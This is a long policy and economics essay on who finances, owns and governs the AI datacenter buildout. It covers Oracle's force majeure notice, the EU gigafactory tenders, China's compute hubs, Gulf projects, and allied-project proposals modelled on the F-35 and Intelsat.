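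The weak point is electricity. The developers first planned gas turbines and diesel generators, but residents and environmental groups objected to the emissions and water use. Oracle and its partners then proposed up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and need very little water. The fuel cells still need a 17-mile gas pipeline, whose completion date has slipped from August 2026 to February 2027.

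In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its contractual obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. The notice could let Oracle suspend some payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening. Oracle said it was not leaving the project and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

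By the Carnegie model's figures, a year's delay on 2.45 GW would destroy about $13 billion of value, and Oracle's notice is an early step in deciding who bears that loss. Without protection, Oracle could owe rent on a campus that has no power and so gives it nothing to sell to OpenAI. If Oracle is protected, the developer would lose the rent it needs to make its loan payments. The loan reportedly already trades below face value, so a bank that sells its share now takes a loss before anyone has missed a payment.

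The notice could also be a bargaining tool. The developer has sunk its money into a desert site designed around one tenant, which is the position Williamson described. A tenant with a credible right to withhold rent could use it to ask for lower rent. Outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle wants lower rent or is only being careful, because it would send the same notice either way. American courts tend to read force majeure clauses narrowly, so Oracle might lose at trial.

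### An investor-led alternative

The AI Infrastructure Partnership works in the opposite order, raising money first and looking for assets afterwards. The investment firm BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and MGX founded it in September 2024, aiming to raise $30 billion from investors and reach a total of up to $100 billion with borrowing. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025. That October the partnership, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned had around 50 campuses in North and South America, with more than 5 GW of capacity running or planned.

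A tenant that threatens to leave has much less leverage over an owner of 50 campuses than over the owner of one, because the larger owner can refuse its demands and still have income from the other sites. A delay like Jupiter's also affects only a small part of the portfolio. Investors in such a group depend on overall demand for datacenters more than on OpenAI's survival.

Buying Aligned changed who owned its existing buildings and plans but did not in itself add any computing capacity. The new owners will add capacity only if they use their money to build faster than Aligned would have. A portfolio of sites for many customers is also of little use to a developer that wants several gigawatts in one place, built to its own design. OpenAI needed a partner willing to depend on it, and in return it had to sign long leases and, in Ohio, give up its choice of chips.

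### Who can fail, and who has to finish

Dividing the work spreads risk best when the partners would not all get into trouble at once, but in Ohio they probably would. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy and has invested heavily in OpenAI. OpenAI holds a stake in SB Energy, and Nvidia has put money into both. If OpenAI stopped paying, SoftBank would lose money on both the tenant, OpenAI, and the landlord, SB Energy. Nvidia would owe money on its guarantee while losing a major customer. The lenders are better protected, but that protection depends largely on Nvidia.

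These cross-holdings also make contracts harder to enforce. Perera reports that SB Energy has told investors it has no datacenter tenants other than related companies, and that its board may face conflicts of interest in enforcing its rights against one of them. If OpenAI fell behind on rent, SB Energy might be more lenient than an unrelated landlord, at the expense of its other shareholders.

Long chains also make it hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible. At Hyperion the obvious party is Meta, but a resident of Doña Ana County who objects to Jupiter's gas supply could complain to the pipeline company, the maker of the fuel cells, the developer, Oracle or OpenAI. Each controls part of the project and could blame another.

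The worst gap would occur if a project stopped halfway. Suppose SB Energy ran out of money in 2030 with three of the nine Nvidia-backed buildings open. OpenAI would owe rent on those three, and Nvidia's guarantee would cover only those three. SoftBank could pay to finish the rest, but as a shareholder it normally would not have to. Lenders to large projects often require a completion guarantee, in which a parent company promises to finish the work or repay the loan. A county or utility could ask for the same promise before approving a site.

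## How well can governments plan and own the buildout?

Unlike any partnership of firms, a government can order a utility to connect a site, borrow against future taxes, and finish a half-built campus that would never earn enough to repay its lenders. Its role in AI can be as limited as providing land, permits and grid connections. It can also buy or subsidise compute, own the machines, or direct a whole programme, deciding how many chips the country needs, who builds the sites and who uses them. Many governments have tried the more limited roles, but none has yet directed an AI buildout as large as Amazon's or Google's.

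### When a government should own

Supporters of public compute usually begin by arguing that universities, hospitals and safety researchers cannot outbid AI developers for chips, and that companies have little reason to build for customers who cannot pay. They add that an intelligence agency needs to know who can enter the datacenter it uses. They also argue that governments can wait longer for returns, because a treasury can borrow for decades at rates well below the 7 percent or more that Oracle paid in November.

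A government's willingness to wait for returns helps little with computing equipment, which wears out in about five years. Governments also borrow cheaply partly because taxpayers stand behind the loan. Taxpayers therefore still bear the risk that a datacenter will stand empty, even though the interest rate doesn't reflect it.

Critics reply that public tenders are slow, that politicians choose sites to win votes, and that governments are slow to close failing projects. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this last problem the soft budget constraint. A state company that runs out of money can ask the treasury for more, whereas a private builder has to stop.

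*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should own a facility and when it should hire a contractor who owns it. As in Hart's earlier work with Grossman, the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. The manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually harms quality, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, while the government suffers the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, a private owner has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain evenly. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and gets less than half of the gain if the government could carry out the idea with a different manager.

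Effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). For society, the best level of effort is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, the point at which another dollar of effort brings a net dollar of benefit. The private owner ignores the loss of quality and continues until c′(e) = 1, and so cuts too deeply. The public manager cuts too little, stopping when (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1, where λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping that particular manager. Both put too little effort into improving quality, and the public manager usually puts in less than the private owner.

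Invented numbers show how the answer reverses. Suppose that an effort of e saves 20√e, an effort of i on quality is worth 20√i, and λ is one half.

| Quality lost for each $1 saved | Net gain if the contractor owns ($ million) | Net gain if the government owns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 155 | 79 |
| 90 cents | −5 | 44 |

In this example, the government is the better owner once each dollar saved destroys more than about 63 cents' worth of quality.

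Hart and colleagues favoured contractors for weapons, because a government can test a weapon against a specification and wants suppliers to invent. They favoured public ownership for the armed forces and foreign policy, because a government cannot say in advance what it will need and a private owner could demand payment each time the policy changed. A public buyer can check most of what it wants from a datacenter as it would a weapon, by counting the chips and the hours they run. Guarding secret work and handing over the machines in an emergency are harder to specify in a contract, so the case for public ownership is stronger for datacenters that must do these things.

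The model fits datacenters imperfectly. It assumes the service has one buyer and one facility. In practice, a compute supplier can turn to other customers, and a government can turn to other suppliers. The model also leaves out speed, which matters more for AI than for prisons, the paper's main example. Hart and colleagues also note that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal title to it, so a government could own a campus and let a company run it.

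They also considered politicians who are not public-spirited. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because buyers will pay bribes to get a low price. One who hands out jobs to supporters will keep too much in-house.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has chosen to be a customer. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025, and by June the Commission had 76 expressions of interest from possible builders. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) gives the number as 77 and reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had expected four or five.

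The Commission originally aimed to open the competition at the end of 2025. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened it on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It has since extended the deadline again for both sizes of site. The terms in the table come from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, and the chip counts come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) and Agence Europe.

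| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum advanced chips | 25,000, then 75,000 | 100,000 when complete |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the medium sites got extra time so that member states could finish their budgets and commit money. Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. By December 2026, the programme was 22 months old and had no winner. A typical American project takes only slightly longer than that to go from approval to running chips.

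The Commission describes a €30 billion programme, with up to €10 billion from the EU and member states. It first planned €20 billion of public support, according to the Czech newspaper report e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. Only about €1 billion of the EU's own €5 billion is firm, and the first phases of all seven sites would use all of it. The rest depends on a budget that starts in 2028 and that governments have yet to agree. The Commission estimates that a site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A company bidding now has to decide on a site before it knows what most of the public contribution will be.

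Public bodies will pay by buying computing time, and the owners have to find customers for the rest. Three participants doubted that the owners could, in interviews relayed by Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They said few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They also said the tender calls for sites to split their capacity equally between training and running models, while actual demand is closer to 30 percent training and 70 percent running. The advertised public share of 34 percent covers only the chips. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

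Public funding may cover only a small share of a site's cost, as in Portugal's bid for an AI gigafactory. The government has authorised up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 to buy compute from the site, which is expected to cost about €4 billion, and it expects EuroHPC to match that in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Together, the two contributions would be at most a tenth of the cost. The government's help with grid access may be worth more. On 26 November it guaranteed the site a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, enough for roughly 250 MW, if the bid wins, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. Under the Carnegie model, a connection a year earlier would be worth about $1.4 billion to a site that size.

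The siting of the EU's AI gigafactories is political by design. Each site needs a prior commitment from its host state, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, and EuroHPC expects the seven sites to be in at least seven countries. The Swedish telecoms company Telia and its partners, including Nokia, would spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Spreading out the chips would make the system more resilient and let it draw power where the grid has room, but chips in one place are better for training the largest models. State-controlled companies are prominent among the bidders. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* describes an Italian bid led by the telecoms company TIM and coordinated by the post office, now TIM's majority shareholder.

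Some of the capacity would exist without EU money. České Radiokomunikace is already building the datacenter near Prague that it has proposed for EU funding, and says it will run the site even if its bid fails. For a project like that, the funding would mainly give European users access to machines they might otherwise have had to compete for.

If the programme reaches its full size, it will have at least 600,000 chips. If they were all Nvidia Blackwells, each about as powerful as 2.5 of the older H100s, they would match about 1.5 million H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of well over a million H100s. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the hardware, so Europe's sovereign compute will depend on American chip companies.

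### China plans the sites but lacks the chips

China's government has gone further in planning where compute should go. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, named eight regional hubs and steered new datacenters towards western provinces with cheap power. The aim was 300 exaflops by 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The official national total was 788 exaflops by June 2025, but it counts calculations at lower precision, which chips do much faster (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), so it doesn't show that China beat its target. At that lower precision, the total equals about 800,000 H100s spread across the whole country.

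Chinese local governments have built datacentres that nobody needed. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that as much as 80 percent of newly built capacity stood idle. That figure is probably extreme, and occupancy at the Horinger New Area, one of the programme's clusters in Inner Mongolia, is reportedly about 76 percent. The idle capacity still illustrates the soft budget constraint, since a company spending its own money would have had more reason to check for customers.

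Horinger is also the best-documented site. Huawei owns the chips there, so the state mainly chooses and prepares the location. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW and $6.4 billion of equipment and buildings in August 2026. Crews began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later, a normal pace for the US. Epoch AI expects another building to open around the end of 2026 and the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

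Horinger is still small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The world's largest AI datacenter had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one of China's biggest sites has about the capacity that the leading sites had two years earlier. Money is a poor explanation for the gap, because Horinger cost about $38 million per megawatt, close to the $41 million that Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply for an American campus. But each megawatt at Horinger provides around 480 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2.

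The shortage starts with memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data, and American export controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory to use as Huawei and gets nearly three times the computing power from each gigabyte, a combined lead of around 200 to one. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving a lead of about 100 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

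The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues on similar grounds for keeping the controls. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in a year than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers would probably use them, because the software for domestic chips is buggy and badly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. Beijing can order provinces to prepare land and utilities to connect it, but such orders cannot produce memory chips.

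### The Gulf's state-backed companies

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, companies backed by the ruler's money plan the buildout. Abu Dhabi's G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW campus announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain the same month, and Humain's chief executive said the company would reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034.

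These companies avoid most of what slows the European programme. They answer to one shareholder, who doesn't need a tender, a vote or a quick return, and they have foreign tenants. But they need an American export licence for every advanced Nvidia chip. In November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for each company. Carnegie reports that 100,000 chips at Abilene drew a little over 200 MW. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW.

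The war with Iran added a risk that state money can insure against but not remove. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million, 19 times the earlier price. At that rate, insuring just the chips for a 1 GW campus, worth about $28 billion, would cost $1.4 billion. An ordinary developer might build elsewhere, but the purpose of G42 and Humain is to build at home.

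### Public research machines

The American and British governments own compute, mostly supercomputers for scientists, but their share of AI computing has shrunk. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies held about 40 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Britain, Germany and Japan were once leaders in supercomputing but now play marginal roles.

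In 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics access to compute and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That total is about four days of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that relied heavily on company contributions. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as possible commons, meaning shared resources whose users help set the rules, as irrigation farmers have done for centuries. The comparison is useful for deciding who gets time on the machines, but it doesn't help with buying them.

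In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about three times Horinger's present capacity. Argonne has decades of experience running supercomputers, but it turned to the private sector for the capital. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, and companies that put in money share the use of the machine.

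Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in Bristol in July 2025. The government has promised up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030, enough for about 65 MW at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

Britain's record on larger machines shows how political cycles can disrupt public projects. A Conservative government chose Edinburgh for a national supercomputer in 2023. Labour cancelled the £800 million plan in August 2024, after the university had spent £31 million on a building for it, then promised up to £750 million in June 2025 to revive it. Ministers stopped the project quickly, which governments are usually criticised for failing to do, but they did so because they were short of money, and they restarted it within a year. An AI developer could not have planned its next model around a machine with such uncertain funding.

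### A compute reserve

On 6 November 2025, Altman wrote on X that governments might reasonably build and own AI infrastructure for themselves, decide how to use it and keep the profits. He also thought a national strategic reserve of computing power made sense. He said OpenAI did not want government guarantees. The day before, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had caused an outcry by raising the idea of a federal backstop for the company's borrowing.

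The computing equipment in a 1 GW reserve would lose about $5.6 billion in value a year whether or not anyone used it, whereas the oil in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stays usable for decades. With buildings and power infrastructure included, the computing reserve would cost about $6.2 billion a year before electricity and staff. A government would therefore have to keep it in use, either with public research that can be paused in an emergency or with paying tenants who accept that they may have to leave.

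A government could get much the same protection without owning anything. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, American airlines promise to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis, and in return they can compete for its peacetime business. A cloud company could promise a share of its chips on similar terms. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, which has a 90-day notice period, already sets a price for compute that the owner can take back.

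By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, such a promise is good enough when the government can say in advance what it will need, such as a number of chips within a number of days. It is weaker for secret work that needs a special building and cleared staff. This supports a smaller reserve than Altman's phrase suggests, run for defence and intelligence, with contracts for the government's other needs. Altman has an interest in the answer, because a government that built its own compute would compete with OpenAI for chips but might also become a large customer for its models.

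### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, with long federal contracts for AI, cloud and datacenter companies. Earlier that year the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a similar programme by 2027 or 2028.

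*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals might sabotage a Manhattan Project for AI before it succeeded. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also made the Manhattan Project comparison, but the mission is much smaller. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and data for scientific research, and the order itself provided no new money.

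The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share today would be about $130 billion, enough for a little over 3 GW of datacenter capacity at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. The five hyperscalers expect to spend six times as much in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh now puts the private buildout at 3.6 percent of GDP a year, so to replace it the federal government would need to spend nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share, roughly what it spends on defence.

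A compute programme would also be hard to end. The wartime plants kept making bomb material for decades. If a government bought 3 GW a year, then from about the sixth year, replacing its oldest chips would take about two-thirds of the budget before it added any capacity.

The government would be short of experienced companies as well as money. The Army directed the original Manhattan Project and owned the plants, but companies built and ran them, including DuPont at Hanford and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge. The project had no private atomic industry to compete with. The companies with experience in AI are already busy with their own datacenter campuses, so a public programme would have to hire them away from that work or put its orders ahead of their other customers'.

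### What the law allows

American law makes it fairly easy for the government to give some orders priority over others. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose powers lapse unless Congress renews them, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before any others. The commission wanted AI equipment to have the highest priority rating under the act. The act also allows the government to promise purchases and to install equipment in private plants. It originally allowed the government to requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

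A president would almost certainly need a new law to seize private datacenter campuses in peacetime. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so without Congress. An older military statute lets a president take over plants that refuse compulsory orders when war has begun or is imminent. But it covers factories that make goods, so a court might well find that it doesn't apply to datacenters, which sell computing time.

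Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. Ministers can make emergency regulations that allow requisition, even without compensation, but Parliament has to approve the regulations and they expire after 30 days. That is long enough to run an urgent job on requisitioned chips but far too short to train a leading model.

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation, normally the market price, for private property it takes. For a gigawatt campus, a court could award far more than the $41 billion it cost to build, since its life-cycle value is around $100 billion in the Carnegie model. The government would be paying to avoid two years of construction. It would often have to pay several owners. At Hyperion, it would have to compensate Blue Owl's joint venture for the building and Meta for the chips and the lease.

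Priority orders also apply only within the United States. The US government can require Nvidia to fill its orders first, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. A government that took over a datacenter campus could not force the engineers to stay, so at first it might have to ask the previous operator to run the machines.

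## Should allied governments build together?

An American priority order applies only within the United States, and much of the supply chain for AI chips lies abroad. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, it includes ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC needs, and essential suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Allied governments could reach more of this chain together than any of them could alone. They could jointly own a programme that trains the leading models, or they could agree on permits, minerals and standards and let companies do the building.

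### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted in July 2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies to train the largest AI models. The members would be the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and European allies such as Britain, France and the Netherlands. The companies could include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, the largest cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments would secure land, permits and power and guard the site against spies, while the companies would supply the chips and run the machines.

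Other buyers would already have ordered the current chips by the time governments agreed, so the partnership would promise to buy the next generation. It would build one cluster in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If that worked, it would repeat this with each new generation of chips, every year or two. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, which would lead private developers to join.

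People often call such a scheme a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. AI's costs are following a similar path to those of particle accelerators, which became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money. But Belfield thinks CERN is a poor guide, because it is a scientific project with little military importance and can include rival states. Leading AI models have military uses, and a rival inside the project could steal them. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

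Belfield prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies. The allies joined in three tiers based on how much they paid, and a country's tier determined how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and how early it got its aircraft. He puts the initial research and development cost at $400 billion, which probably includes buying the aircraft, and the lifetime cost in the trillions. He also notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Delays would do more damage to a compute project, because a late fighter can still fly for decades, while a late cluster may open with outdated chips.

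Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run would need a 5 GW cluster, which would cost so much that a company would be "betting the company" on it. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, 5 GW costs about $205 billion, less than Amazon's total planned capital expenditure for 2026. Sharing the cost is therefore a weaker reason for an allied project than it was when Belfield wrote, although the cash deficits at Alphabet and Meta suggest that there are limits to what companies can afford.

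### How the ranking holds up

Belfield compares the allied project with a private one, run by large technology companies, and a national one, run by a single government, on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy and safety, followed by the national project and then the private one. He also ranks it first on avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace and preventing misuse by whoever controls the AI, but there the private project is second and the national one last. On security against theft, the national project is first, the allied project second and the private one last. On feasibility, the private project is first, the national one second and the allied project last.

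The security ranking has the best support. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, which would probably stop a criminal syndicate. A government can demand background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. A company that imposed these rules alone would struggle to hire. Belfield ranks the allied project behind the national one on security because more partners give spies more ways in.

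In his rankings on safety and misuse, Belfield assumes that allies could restrain Washington. Yet he expects the US government to make the decisions and merely notify or consult its partners, whose main power would be to leave. An ally that withdrew would leave behind the machines, which would be on American soil and under American guard. Taiwan and the Netherlands could still hold back the next generation of chips, but Australia could make no comparable threat. Belfield also gives little argument for his ranking of the private project on misuse. He says companies lack sufficient safeguards against it but ranks them above a national government, presumably because a government could use AI to undermine democracy.

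Belfield doesn't add up the ranks, but with equal weights the allied project totals 10 and the other two total 16 each, where lower is better. The private project would tie with the allied one only if feasibility counted four times as much as each of the other properties.

Feasibility should be multiplied by the other six properties, not added to them as in such sums, because they matter only if the project happens. If an allied project has a 5% chance of happening, its advantages should count for 5% of their full value. Companies are already building, so on this view a modest improvement in how they build could be worth more than a much better project that probably won't exist. Belfield's best reply is that the pilot would let governments test the idea before committing hundreds of billions. His seven properties also leave out speed, and he concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic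 than private development.

### How Intelsat shared ownership, votes and use

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought, draws on a commercial precedent. The United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites through an organisation called Intelsat.

Intelsat's founding agreement dates from August 1964, and the British government published it as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid. The United States had a 61 percent share, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. It had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and could favour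 members' own industries only when bids were comparable.

The committee tried to act unanimously. When it couldn't, it decided most matters by simple majority, which the United States held alone. Fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed another 12.5 points on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. For some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee hadn't decided within 60 days. The United States could then win with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

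The permanent agreement, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), tied each member's investment to its share of the traffic, so heavier users paid more and, for most kinds of traffic, had more votes. But no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and a separate assembly gave every government one vote. According to Forethought, the United States had expected to lose influence in this second round and accepted that in exchange for a quick first agreement on its own terms.

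Much of this could work for compute, because an operator can meter chip-hours as easily as telephone circuits. A country that used 8 percent of the chip-hours would pay for 8 percent of the next campus and cast 8 percent of the votes. Sharing the machines would be harder, because a leading training run may need a whole cluster for months, while thousands of telephone calls can run side by side. Members would then have to take turns or train one model together. The 1971 agreement kept specialised military services off Intelsat's satellites, and armed forces set up their own satellites. That separation would be harder to keep with AI, because one model may serve both hospitals and weapons designers.

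Intelsat was also much smaller than the AI buildout. Its members planned for an initial cost of $200 million, or about $2 billion today. That would buy about 50 MW of AI campus at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the precedent as the basis of a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The author calls the paper a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

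The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later members, including companies, could buy 23 percent. The remaining 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train leading models themselves. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban runs that large everywhere else.

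Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major ones, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty attached to the plan requires only the two-thirds vote. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, slightly more than two-thirds. It could then make even major decisions alone, unless the treaty fixed its share of the votes or also required the founders' agreement.

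The plan relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the compute would sit outside the United States, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the datacenters, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. This would restrain Washington far more than Belfield's consultation would, but it would be expensive. By Carnegie's figures, the extra time needed to build in Germany instead of the United States would cost about $8.8 billion per gigawatt. Spreading one training run across countries also slows it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. A government with a kill switch could also threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute.

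### The looser coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition in which groups of democracies would make separate agreements where cooperation is useful, without setting up a formal organisation. National bodies that screen foreign investment for security risks, such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, would fast-track AI projects from other countries in the coalition. Governments would also recognise one another's safety tests, so that developers didn't have to repeat them in every market.

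Countries with strong demand for critical minerals, such as India, Japan and the United States, could guarantee purchases to steady prices for new suppliers, and South Korea could offer cheap loans. The coalition could also give its members preference in chip exports, as the Biden administration's tiered rule did, but on terms the members had negotiated.

The United States would gain sites and electricity that it may run short of at home, including Canadian hydropower and Australian solar power. Allies would gain some control over datacenters on their soil, because a government can tax and inspect a building whose owner has already spent billions on it. This is a real advantage, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a host doesn't automatically control the models a foreign company trains there, and that a model falls behind once its provider stops updating it.

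The looser coalition would cost taxpayers much less than Belfield's or Forethought's project. It would fit how companies are now carrying out the buildout, and no country would have to wait for all the others. It would also leave the most important decisions about the strongest models with a few companies and the government that regulates them.

### Would Washington agree, and would the others pay?

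Washington needs partners less for AI than it did for satellites. In the 1960s it needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations, and a purely American system would not have given it the propaganda victory it wanted over the Soviet Union. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. All the major reported AI datacenters in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

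The allies' strength is the chip supply chain, where the United States depends on them more than it did for satellites. Belfield and Forethought both suggest that allies could threaten to withhold supplies or start their own project. Belfield doubts that they would go very far with this, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Forethought answers that its plan would leave the United States with most of the control, so even a weak threat might be enough to persuade it.

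The Forethought paper also argues that American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity than to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. In that case, allies would mainly offer money, which companies are already providing. If leaders did expect a sudden leap, allies might make far more serious threats, but Washington would also have more reason to keep the technology to itself. An agreement looks difficult in both cases.

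Partners would also be tempted to let others pay. If the project cost $1 trillion, the American share would be $520 billion and the other eight founders would owe $150 billion between them. Intelsat handled reluctant members well. No member had to contribute beyond the first $200 million, but if one declined, the others could take over its share, and its votes shrank accordingly. A loose coalition can't do this because it has no votes to take away. If three governments guarantee the price of a mineral, for example, the new mines help every buyer, including countries that paid nothing.

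Both joint projects would probably be slow to start. Intelsat took two years to get from the American law that created it to a signed agreement, which is fast for a treaty. Its first satellite went up eight months later, but COMSAT had ordered it before anyone signed. An AI project could copy this only by taking over campuses that companies had already started. Otherwise, if talks began in early 2027 and took two years, the first chips would start running in about 2031, even at the American pace of construction. Europe's gigafactories, which also need several governments to commit money, still have no winning bidder.

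### How China might react

Belfield would exclude China, while Forethought would invite it to join as an ordinary member. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips the project would need, would therefore have no founder's vote.

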